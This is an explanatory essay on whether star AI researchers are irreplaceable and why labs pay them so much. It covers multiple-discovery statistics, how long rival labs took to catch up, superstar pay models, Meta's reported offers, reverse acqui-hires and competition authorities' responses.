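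The same history also contains a strong counterexample to the evidence so far, which makes stars look fairly replaceable at the level of a field. Soviet and American mathematicians worked for decades with little contact, and their mathematics developed differently. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold started lines of research that Americans pursued much less than the size of their profession would suggest. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott started lines of research on manifolds, and Soviet mathematicians never built a comparable body of work. Borjas and Doran attribute these gaps to the lack of a similar founder on the other side.

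The gap had practical consequences. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. In 1990 he asked a Soviet visitor and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

Politics and money also shaped the two traditions. The Soviet state, for example, made statistics a risky subject and had less money for computers. A difference in how many papers each side wrote also doesn't prove that either would have missed any particular theorem. Still, this comparison is the best evidence that one or two people can change a field's direction for decades. The studies of deaths could not have detected such an effect, because they started with subfields that the stars had already helped to build.

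### Would someone else have found it?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Darwin and Wallace both came up with natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas took such cases as evidence that people make discoveries once the groundwork is ready, so losing any one inventor changes little. *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, a biomedical researcher's memoir, similarly suggests that without Watson and Crick, others would have found the double helix within a year or two.

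Robert Merton took the argument further in 1961. He argued that independent duplication is the normal pattern in science, and that we often fail to see it because people abandon a project, or never publish it, when a rival gets there first. He also offered a way to reconcile this with the existence of genius. The physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that others also made, but it took about 30 different people to match them, so he was hard to replace even though each of his discoveries was replaceable.

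The weakness of the argument lies in how people compile the lists. Anyone who searches for duplicated discoveries will find some, and the list alone doesn't reveal how many discoveries had only one author. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested a way to estimate this in 1963. Imagine 1,000 ideas that are ready for someone to find, and suppose that researchers search independently and make one discovery per idea on average. The number of finders per idea then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events:

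P(n finders) = e⁻¹ / n!

The formula gives about 368 ideas with no finder, 368 with one, 184 with two, 61 with three and 15 with four. Merton's collection was close to this, with 179 discoveries made by two finders, 51 by three and 17 by four.

If the model is right, 368 of the 632 discoveries, or 58%, had only one finder, so not every idea has a backup even though duplication is common. Without that person, the idea would have to wait until someone else happened to look in the right place. Another 368 ideas that nobody found are just as important, because no list of discoveries can include them. The model treats every idea as equally easy to find, though, and the ones that matter most may be harder than average.

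### How soon other AI labs caught up

AI offers several cases with clear dates.

| Result | First public version | A later match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, a way to generate images and other data | Kingma and Welling, December 2013 | Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, January 2014 | 4 weeks |
| Language model on the scale of GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | Naver's HyperCLOVA, May 2021 | 12 months |
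| Model at roughly the level of GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 months |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI, 19 July 2025 | Google DeepMind, 21 July 2025 | 2 days |

The reasoning models are the most informative of these cases because they involved a real change of method. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length, and showed that it did better the longer it worked on a problem. The company published few details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released R1 with a paper explaining the training method. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its own version the same day.

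Whoever had the central insight at OpenAI seems to have given the company a lead of a few months. This supports Ogburn and Thomas less strongly than it first appears to, because DeepSeek and Moonshot already knew that the approach worked. They could see roughly what performance to aim for, and OpenAI had said publicly that reinforcement learning was the key. A lab in that position can drop most of its other ideas and keep going when early experiments fail. OpenAI had to choose this direction while it was still one unproven possibility among many.

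It therefore took four months to copy a known result, and finding it independently would probably have taken longer. OpenAI's own search certainly took longer, since at least ten months passed between the first reports of the project and the release. Reuters reported on the project, then called Q*, in November 2023 and later identified Q* as an earlier name for the company's work on reasoning.

Without o1, another group would probably have made the same discovery within about a year, though nobody can verify this. Several groups already had many of the pieces. Google researchers had shown in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. That summer, Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to reach a silver-medal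 score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and its researchers published a study of how extra computation while answering improves a model's results.

Separate AI teams do sometimes reach the same result at about the same time, but copying can be ruled out in only two rows of the table. The variational autoencoder papers appeared too close together for either team to have borrowed the idea from the other. The two gold-medal systems were also built separately, although the annual contest set the timing of their results.

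Backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each connection in a neural network, did not depend on any single discoverer. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, and Paul Werbos discussed its use for neural networks in his 1974 thesis. But the idea had little influence until 1986, when a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known. The delay suggests that people who could recognise the idea's importance and persuade others of it were at least as scarce as people who could come up with it.

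The Transformer is the case that matters most for claims about rare insight, and nobody else is known to have invented it independently. A month before Google's researchers published it in June 2017, a team at Facebook proposed a different design, based on convolutions, that also let a model process a whole passage in parallel. Others were therefore working on the same problem, but nobody knows whether they would have arrived at the same solution in one year or five.

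### How long the delay might be

A simple model helps to put the evidence together. Suppose a field would find a certain idea after T years on average, and one researcher accounts for a share s of its chance of finding it at any moment. Without that person, the average wait becomes T / (1 − s), so the delay is

delay = T × s / (1 − s)

Suppose a field would find an idea in three years, and its star is 22 times as productive as the median researcher, as the one-in-1,000 researcher is under the lognormal distribution with σ = 1. In a field of 200 people, the star accounts for about 6% of the chance of finding the idea, and losing them delays it by a little over two months. In a field of ten, the star accounts for about 60%, and the delay is about four and a half years.

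The figures are only illustrative, but they show why the number of people looking for an idea can matter as much as how good the best of them is. They also suggest why small fields in Moscow could depend so heavily on Kolmogorov while large biomedical subfields continued without their stars. The model leaves out the fall in collaborators' output, which would lengthen the delay, and the arrival of outsiders, which would shorten it.

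When several well-funded labs are already pursuing the same work, losing one star probably sets the field back by somewhere between a few weeks and a year. A delay of a few weeks would be too small to measure. For an idea that almost nobody else takes seriously, the delay could be many years, and the studies of deaths and departures can't rule that out because they count papers and would miss an idea that never appeared. A researcher's move from one AI lab to another should delay the field much less than either kind of loss. The effect on the two companies can be far larger, because even a four-month lead may be worth a great deal to a lab.

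## Why companies bid so much for one researcher

If losing a star delays a well-funded field by only weeks or months, the size of the offers needs explaining. Part of the explanation comes from *The Economics of Superstars*, a 1981 paper in which the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. One reason is that quantity doesn't make up for quality, since hearing ten mediocre singers does not add up to one outstanding performance. The other is that recordings and broadcasts let one singer reach a huge audience at little extra cost. When everyone can buy the best, a small difference in quality can produce a large difference in income.

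Many jobs are indivisible in the same way. Autor (2026) explains in *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that an employer can't combine many workers into one "super-worker", so wages need not be proportional to skill. Similarly, a lab choosing the design of its next large training run can't launch ten mediocre designs and add up the results.

### How small differences in talent become large differences in pay

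*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) models why companies bid so much for chief executives. The model assumes that talent multiplies the resources a person directs. An executive of talent T adds C × S × T to the value of a company of size S, where C measures how much talent matters. The same executive is therefore worth twice as much to a company twice as large.

A company's size determines which executive it can hire. Suppose one executive would raise any company's value by 0.2% and another by 0.1%, and that one company is worth $100 billion and the other $10 billion. The total gain is $200 million + $10 million = $210 million if the better executive works at the larger company, but only $120 million if the two are swapped. The larger company can always outbid the smaller one for the better executive, so the nth best executive ends up at the nth largest company.

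Pay then has to keep every company content with the executive it has. At each rank, the extra pay for a slightly better executive must equal the extra value that executive would create there:

w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n)

Here w′(n) and T′(n) are the changes in pay and talent from one rank to the next. An executive's pay equals what the least talented executive could earn elsewhere, plus the sum of the changes in pay up to the executive's own rank. These changes are large near the top because the companies are large, even if the differences in talent are tiny.

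To solve the equation, Gabaix and Landier needed the spread of company sizes, which they could measure, and the spread of talent, which they could not. For talent they used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, which shows that the gaps between neighbours near the top follow roughly the same mathematical form in almost every standard distribution. The result is the model's core equation:

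w(n) = D × S(n\*)^(β/α) × S(n)^(γ − β/α)

S(n) is the size of the executive's own company and S(n\*) is the size of a reference company, for which they use the 250th largest. D is a constant that depends on talent and its effect. The exponent α describes how fast company size falls with rank, β describes the shape of the talent distribution, and γ describes how an executive's effect grows with company size. US data suggest that α and γ are about 1 and β is about 2/3, which gives

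w(n) = D × S(n\*)^(2/3) × S(n)^(1/3)

A company eight times as large as another pays its chief executive twice as much. But if every company grows eightfold, chief executives' pay rises eightfold too, even with the same people in the same jobs, because rival bidders also have more at stake.

In 2004 the reference company was worth $25 billion and paid its chief executive, ranked 250th, about $8.3 million. Gabaix and Landier calculated that replacing this executive with the best one for a year, at no extra cost, would raise the company's value by 0.016%, or about $4 million. But the best executive earns 6.3 times as much, or about $44 million more, so the reference company has no reason to hire them. The largest company in the model is 250 times the size, so the same percentage gain there is worth about $1 billion.

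Gabaix and Landier did not measure anyone's ability directly to get the 0.016%. They worked backwards from pay, assuming a competitive market, to find how small the differences in talent could be. They define talent as the market's estimate of it, based on noisy signals such as past performance, and say that true differences are surely larger.

*CEO Pay and Firm Size*, a later test by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, supported the link between pay and company size. Average firm value fell by 17% in 2007–2009 while chief executives' pay fell by 28%. In 2009–2011 firm value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. But the original model doesn't fit the United States between 1936 and 1970, when executive pay hardly changed, or Japan in the 1980s, when company values rose sharply and pay apparently did not. Social norms, weak boards and promotion from within can weaken the link.

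### The same calculation for a researcher

For an AI lab, the resource that talent multiplies is mostly compute. A researcher who picks better experiments or finds a more efficient training method gets more out of the same chips. If a package costs P a year and the researcher influences yearly spending of B, it pays for itself when the spending becomes more productive by at least

g = P / B

A $300 million package over four years costs $75 million a year. That is 0.15% of $50 billion, roughly what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. A lab with that compute budget can justify the package if it believes the researcher would add more than a 0.15% increase in compute would.

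| Yearly spending the researcher influences | Improvement that covers $75 million | Value of a 0.1% improvement | Value of a 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 15% | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| $5 billion | 1.5% | $5 million | $50 million |
| $50 billion | 0.15% | $50 million | $500 million |
| $200 billion | 0.04% | $200 million | $2 billion |

The $5 billion row is roughly what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The $200 billion row matches Alphabet's guidance for its total capital spending in 2026, which *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元* (刘 and 吕, 2026) reports as $195–205 billion. Much of that spending serves cloud customers and other products, so no single AI researcher influences all of it.

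In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann argued that paying $100 million over four years is "pretty cheap" compared with the value of making inference (running the company's models for users) 1% or 5% more efficient. The package costs $25 million a year, so a 1% saving covers it once inference costs $2.5 billion a year, a small fraction of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure. Mann's example is ordinary efficiency work that a lab can measure, and it doesn't require a breakthrough.

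The weakest part of the calculation is B, because few researchers influence a lab's whole budget. Someone whose work affects $1 billion of a $50 billion budget has to improve that part by 7.5%, which is much harder. The calculation should also compare the star with the next-best candidate. If a less famous researcher at $5 million a year would have found most of the same improvements, the remaining improvements have to justify the star's package.

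A better training method can keep saving compute after its inventor has left, so the hire can be worth more than one year's savings. But a researcher may leave before finding anything. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, returned to Google in August 2024 through a deal with his start-up and left for OpenAI less than two years later, according to Quartz (2026).

Finally, the 0.15% is an average over good and bad outcomes. A one-in-fifty chance of a 7.5% improvement has the same expected value as a certain 0.15% improvement. Because luck affects individual projects so much, a lab that hires for new ideas is probably buying something closer to the small chance of a large improvement.

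### Recipes, rivals and reputation

A recruit may be valuable for reasons that have little to do with future discoveries, the most concrete being knowledge of how another lab trains its models. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on hiring in China, describes companies as buying "recipes". A recipe includes the model's size, the mix of training data, the order of the training stages and many small tricks. Much of it is unwritten and known only to people who have seen what failed. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so a person who knows which experiments to skip can save a company several times their salary.

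The report's main example is Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024 for about 10 million yuan a year. According to the report, he drove rapid progress in ByteDance's multimodal models and laid the foundation for Seedance, its video generator. This account comes largely from recruiters and insiders, and ByteDance also had plenty of chips and other good researchers, so nobody can say how much later the progress would have come without him. Knowledge like his mainly helps a company catch up with its competitors.

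A company may also bid to keep someone away from a competitor. Suppose a researcher would be worth $60 million a year to either of two labs, and each lab would lose $40 million a year if the other hired them. Each is then willing to pay up to $100 million a year. If they bid to that limit, the winner pays $40 million more than the researcher's work is worth, so both labs end up $40 million worse off than if neither had bid.

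*AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese business commentary, argues that the highest packages mainly reflect what buyers would lose to a rival if they didn't hire the person. It says the premium goes to whichever position is currently the bottleneck, so if the bottleneck moves, the same person's price falls even if they are just as good at the job.

Companies rarely admit to hiring someone in order to weaken a rival, so direct evidence for this motive is thin. There is better evidence that companies worry about losing researchers. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's biggest risk was failing to keep its team stable, and that money and resources were not a problem. By then Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance had each hired an important DeepSeek researcher. They may have wanted to weaken DeepSeek, or they may simply have wanted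 good people.

Stars may also attract other recruits. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*, Amy Anton, a recruiter who used to lead North American hiring at Google DeepMind, compares star researchers to a star quarterback whom other players want to join. The best evidence for this is still that the evolutionary biology departments recruited better people after hiring a star.

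The AI figures are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026), citing the data company Zeki, reports that in 2025 Anthropic gained 22 research and advanced engineering staff for every one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, the company known for the largest offers. These ratios also depend on a company's growth, reputation and mission, so Meta's low figure doesn't show that its stars attracted nobody. Mann says that colleagues at Anthropic turn down offers like Meta's because they care more about influencing how AI develops. Mark Zuckerberg told The Information that having the most compute per researcher helps Meta attract the best people. This is the matching that Gabaix and Landier's model predicts, with compute in place of company size.

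Part of a large package may only replace what the recruit gives up. Employees of AI start-ups usually receive shares or options over several years and lose any they have not yet received if they leave. For someone who would forfeit $80 million, a $100 million offer is a gain of $20 million. An employer may also have to offer a great deal to recruit someone who could found a company instead. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026 and started a company two months later. 万 reports that investors valued it at $2 billion, although it had no product, revenue or public name. But stakes in private companies are hard to turn into cash, as 宁 points out, so a recruit might accept a smaller sum in a listed company's shares. Companies seldom publish the details of a package, so it is difficult to say how much of a headline figure compensates for lost equity.

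### What investors infer from a departure

Hiring a famous researcher can signal to investors that a company is serious about AI, and losing one can make them doubt it. In June 2026 Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% over the week, according to Morningstar's *Alphabet*. In August they fell by over 4% in a day, a loss of more than $180 billion, when the veteran engineer Jeff Dean and several colleagues left and Demis Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind.

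We can't tell from these figures what the researchers were worth. 财联社's *OpenAI、Anthropic左右开弓挖人 谷歌遭遇近一年最惨一跌* (2026) gives other reasons for the fall in June, including Google's weak position in AI coding tools, the $141 billion it had raised through debt and share sales since October, and the threat of a price war with Microsoft. A departure may also make investors suspect that something else is wrong, in which case keeping the person would only have delayed the bad news. Morningstar left its estimate of Alphabet's fair value unchanged and called the fall a buying opportunity.

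Even so, executives could rationally pay to avoid such a reaction. Based on the August figures, Alphabet was worth roughly $4.5 trillion. If keeping one well-known researcher prevented a lasting fall of 0.01%, shareholders would avoid losing about $450 million. But this evidence is about departures, and it doesn't show that investors reward a company as strongly for hiring someone.

### Whether bidders pay too much

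In an auction where nobody knows the true value of the prize, the winner tends to be whoever overestimates it most. Economists call this the winner's curse. The petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it in 1971, after oil companies had earned disappointing returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico.

Suppose five labs want to hire a researcher who would be worth $75 million a year to any of them. Their estimates of that value are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of $30 million. On average, the highest estimate will be about $110 million and the second-highest about $90 million. If each lab bids up to its own estimate, the price rises until the second-highest bidder drops out. The winner then pays about $90 million on average for work worth $75 million, even though the labs as a group did not overestimate the researcher's value.

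Companies can easily overpay for a researcher, because outsiders know little about the researcher's record inside a frontier lab. The current employer knows more, so if it declines to match an offer, it may have a good reason, which should worry the winning bidder.

Some companies' mistakes can also raise pay at the others. In Gabaix and Landier's model of executive pay, if 10% of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, pay roughly doubles across the whole market, but it falls by only 9% if 10% decide to pay half as much. The increase is larger because a company willing to pay double competes for talent as if it were many times larger. Pay also doubles if companies generally underestimate the cost of paying people in stock by half, and a company that estimates the cost correctly still has to pay double to keep its executive. Frontier labs pay heavily in stock, so the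 same error could be inflating their offers.

Public bidding for stars could also make Meta's existing staff feel undervalued and lead some to leave, Anton warned in 2025. An experiment at the University of California supports this concern. Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez (2012) told some employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those paid less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those paid more were no happier. If a lab had to give 2,000 employees an extra $50,000 a year each to ease such discontent, it would spend $100 million a year, more than the star's own package in the example above.

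But the winner's curse is strongest when the prize is worth the same to every bidder, whereas a researcher is worth more to some companies than to others. Better judgement is worth ten times as much to a lab spending $50 billion on compute as to one spending $5 billion, so the highest bidder may be the company with the most to gain. Bidders who know about the curse can also lower their offers. Even a $50 million mistake is only 0.1% of a $50 billion budget, and a company may consider that a small price for reducing the risk of falling behind.

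Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, pointed out that Meta made $62.4 billion in profit in 2024, and that someone who could raise that by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. But he said it was "not obvious" whether star researchers are overpaid or underpaid, because nobody knows how transformative AI will be or whether one company will take most of the market. Whether one company dominates matters especially for defensive bids, because losing a researcher to a rival does less damage if several labs can prosper.

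No public accounts compare the cost of these packages with what the recruits added, so it is unclear whether they are worth the money. Companies seem most likely to overpay when they bid based on reputation or to block a rival, and least likely when they hire someone to cut a large, measurable compute bill.

### What record pay reveals about talent

Researchers' pay can rise enormously without any change in their ability. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, to a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Someone who could make that spending 1% more productive would have been worth about $4 million a year in 2023 and nearly $400 million a year at the 2026 rate. *Winner-Take-All Markets* similarly attributes the growth in top earners' incomes in general to a change in the distribution of opportunities, not of talent.

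If this is right, researchers' pay should fall when compute budgets fall, as chief executives' pay fell with company values in 2007–2009. This has not yet been tested in AI. 宁 puts the planned 2026 capital spending of the four largest cloud companies at over $700 billion, more than 70% above the previous year. One sign of strain is that Alphabet spent more cash than it generated in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since it went public, according to 刘 and 吕.

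The ratio between two salaries is a poor guide to the ratio between two people's abilities. A researcher on $75 million a year earns about 227 times the $330,000 median that Cottier and colleagues used for earlier models. At a lab spending $50 billion on compute, an edge of about 0.15% over someone paid the median is enough to justify the difference. The edge could also be much larger, because an employer only has to outbid its rivals, not pay everything a researcher is worth to it. Record pay is good evidence that compute budgets are huge and that good judgement is useful, but not that one researcher is a thousand times better than the next.

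A record price for a researcher doesn't show that money can buy breakthroughs, because a lab could pay it while expecting that the recruit will almost certainly never make one. If a lab spends $50 billion a year on compute, an idea that halved the compute it needed would save $25 billion a year. Counting only one year of savings, a 0.3% chance of finding such an idea each year is worth $75 million a year.

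## The pay packages and acqui-hires of 2024 to 2026

Almost every figure for an individual's pay comes from journalists' unnamed sources or rival companies' executives. Meta declined to comment on individual recruits' pay, according to Axios, and few recruits have discussed it. Some of the best-known figures are press reports that nobody involved has confirmed, and Meta disputes several of them.

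### What Meta offered

The argument over the pay figures began in June 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta was making "giant offers" to many people on his team. Lutz quotes him as saying the offers included signing bonuses of about $100 million and more than that in yearly pay.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered him at a leaked staff meeting. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) reports that Bosworth implied that only a few people in very senior posts might have had such offers, and that the money was a mixture of things, not a sign-on bonus. "The market's hot. It's not that hot," he said. Lucas Beyer, who was leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, wrote that they had not received $100 million for signing and called the story "fake news".

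These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Wired report that Meta offered some people $100 million in total pay for the first year of a longer deal. Bosworth also told employees that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation. Beyer's denial covers only the signing bonus, and only for three people. Most likely, a few offers did reach $100 million, and Altman was wrong about their form or how common they were.

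Wired also reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called this false, and the DeepLearning.AI article adds that none of the ten people Meta had hired from OpenAI by then was offered that much. Mark Zuckerberg said that many of the numbers were inaccurate but that the best people did command "an absolute premium", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

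Ruoming Pang led the team that built Apple's foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI features. Meta confirmed that it had hired him, and Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million over several years, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*. Apple declined to make a counter-offer. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, was the only person at the company who earned more.

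The largest reported offers came from Meta and went to staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. One researcher was offered $1 billion over several years and others between $200 million and $500 million over four, according to NDTV, citing Wired. India Weekly reports that Murati said nobody had accepted and that Meta disputed the scale and nature of the offers. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, joined Meta a few months later.

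| Offer | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | $100 million | Disputed: Altman's claim, which Bosworth and Beyer denied |
| Total pay for a few senior recruits | $100 million | Bosworth acknowledged it to staff, according to Wired |
| Largest packages for recruits | Up to $300 million over four years | Disputed: Wired's report, which Meta denied |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first | Reported by the New York Times |
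| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million over several years | Reported by Bloomberg; Meta confirmed only the hire |
| Thinking Machines staff | $200 million to $1 billion over several years | Disputed: Murati confirmed the refusals, Meta disputes the offers |

TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) suggests that the Thinking Machines staff turned Meta down because they believed in their company's mission. That may be so, but they also had a financial reason to stay. Investors valued the start-up at $12 billion in July 2025, so a 2% stake was worth $240 million on paper.

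Most researchers at Meta earn far less than these amounts. Lutz gives a range of $305,000 to $581,000 a year for Meta's research scientists, with a median of about $400,000. A $300 million package over four years pays $75 million a year, which is nearly 190 times that median and more than Cook's $63 million in 2024.

### How a package pays out

A package usually combines a signing bonus, a salary and a grant of company stock. The stock vests (becomes the employee's property) in instalments, commonly over four years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Meta also typically ties these grants to performance, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the DeepLearning.AI article, and some take longer than four years to vest.

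A hypothetical package with a headline value of $100 million might consist of a $10 million signing bonus, a salary of $500,000 a year and $88 million in stock that vests evenly over four years. The amount the researcher receives depends on how long they stay and on the share price.

| What happens | Total received |
|---|---|
| Stays four years, share price unchanged | $100 million |
| Stays four years, share price halves soon after the grant | $56 million |
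| Leaves after one year, share price unchanged | $32.5 million |
| Leaves after two years, share price halves soon after the grant | $33 million |
| Stays four years, share price doubles soon after the grant | $188 million |

A performance condition adds another risk. If half the stock depends on a target that the researcher misses, the total again falls to $56 million.

Reports disagree about how much of this risk Meta's recruits carry. Lutz writes that their stock often vests immediately, while Bloomberg describes unusually long vesting, though both could be true of different people. The difference matters for the argument between Altman and Bosworth because $88 million of stock that vests on the first day is effectively a signing bonus.

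*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, DeepLearning.AI's review of 2025, also lists payment for forfeited equity among the terms Meta offered, so part of a reported pay figure may only replace what the recruit gave up.

### How an acqui-hire works

When a company wants a whole team, it can make an acqui-hire, a deal whose main purpose is to obtain another company's people. In the older form, the buyer bought the whole start-up and often closed its product. Since 2024 the largest AI companies have preferred a version in which they don't buy the start-up at all, which US senators call a "reverse acqui-hire". It usually goes like this:

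1. The buyer pays the start-up a large fee for a licence to its technology. The licence is normally non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others.
2. The start-up passes much of the fee to its shareholders, either as a dividend or by buying back their shares.
3. The founders and selected researchers resign and take jobs with the buyer.
4. The start-up carries on under new management, with the remaining staff and customers.

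Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024 set the pattern. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $620 million for a licence and another $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring of its staff. Companies normally get nothing when a competitor hires their staff, but Inflection agreed to the departures and was paid for them.

Investors can profit from such a deal. Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, raised money at a valuation of $1 billion in March 2023. When Google made its deal with the company 17 months later, investors sold their shares at a reported valuation of $2.5 billion.

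Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his colleagues. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Bort and Temkin report that the money went to Scale's shareholders as a cash dividend, and estimate that Wang's share was probably more than $100 million. Such payments don't count as salary or bonus, so figures for researchers' pay can leave out much of what a founder receives for moving.

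| Deal | Date | Reported price | Who moved | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of the staff | Non-exclusive licence and a waiver of legal claims |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | $330 million | David Luan and much of the team | Non-exclusive licence |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 others | Non-exclusive licence |
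| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Alexandr Wang and some colleagues | 49% stake |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and part of the research team | Non-exclusive licence |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Jonathan Ross, Sunny Madra and other executives | Non-exclusive licence |

The six deals total about $40 billion, far more than the price of the people alone. Scale and Groq make up 85% of that, and both deals also included highly valuable assets. Meta got nearly half of a large data business, and Nvidia got the right to use a competitor's chip designs. The Character.AI deal is closer to a pure purchase of talent. If the licence had been worth nothing to Google, the fee would come to roughly $85 million per person who moved.

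Companies sometimes recruit a start-up's leaders after failing to buy the start-up. Axios reports that Meta tried to acquire Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and then recruited its chief executive, Daniel Gross. According to The Next Web (2026), Zuckerberg also reportedly offered about $1 billion for Thinking Machines before recruiting its founders one at a time.

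The companies left behind have had mixed fortunes. Character.AI kept its popular app but gave up training its own large models. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, lost its chief executive on a Friday, and by the following Monday the start-up Cognition had agreed to buy the rest of the business. Scale cut about 14% of its staff a month after its deal with Meta, and had also lost work from Meta's rival OpenAI. Employees who stay own shares in a company without its founders, and how much of the fee they receive depends on how many of those shares have vested.

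### What competition authorities have done

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before a large acquisition and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. The act applies when a company acquires "assets or stock", as the law firm Mintz (2026) explains, and employees are neither. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, which helps explain why so many of these deals use non-exclusive licences. Avoiding a review also saves time, since a full investigation can last a year.

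European authorities have been more willing to treat these deals as mergers. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the licence, was a merger it could review, but cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but dropped the case after the member states that had asked for a review withdrew their requests. Germany's cartel office agreed that hiring a team could amount to a merger, but it could not act because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

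The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* argues that licensing a start-up's technology and then recruiting its staff may fall outside EU merger rules because neither step alone is a merger. The Inflection decisions weaken that argument, since the authorities looked at the two steps together. The larger obstacle to reviewing these deals in Europe is that many start-ups have too little revenue to trigger a review.

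US agencies have moved more slowly. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency was beginning to examine acqui-hires to make sure companies were not using them to avoid merger review, according to LexisNexis' *US FTC to scrutinise Big Tech’s talent acquisition deals*. The next month Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the FTC and the Justice Department to act, arguing that such deals concentrate the industry further and could raise prices and stifle innovation.

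The Groq deal has drawn the most attention. According to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia's acqui-hire of Groq*, Nvidia did not submit the deal for merger review, and Groq remained formally independent while its chief executive and chief operating officer joined Nvidia. The Justice Department began looking into the deal soon after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, PYMNTS reports. The deal is a strong example for the senators because Nvidia dominates the AI chip market and Groq was a competitor.

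Regulators would find it harder to stop the people from moving. All six start-ups in the table were based in California, where courts don't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. If they blocked the licence fee, the founders could still resign, and investors and other employees might then get nothing. Stricter review would probably make acqui-hires slower and less attractive, but a company could still recruit a team one person at a time.

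### Noam Shazeer's return to Google and second departure

Noam Shazeer's career shows how much a company will pay for one researcher and how briefly it may keep him. After co-writing the Transformer paper in 2017, he worked with Daniel De Freitas on an early Google chatbot called Meena. Shazeer wrote a memo predicting that chatbots could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars, according to TMTPost's *谷歌一夜蒸发15000亿，只因失去了两个人*, a Chinese account of his career. Google executives declined to release Meena, citing safety and fairness. Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

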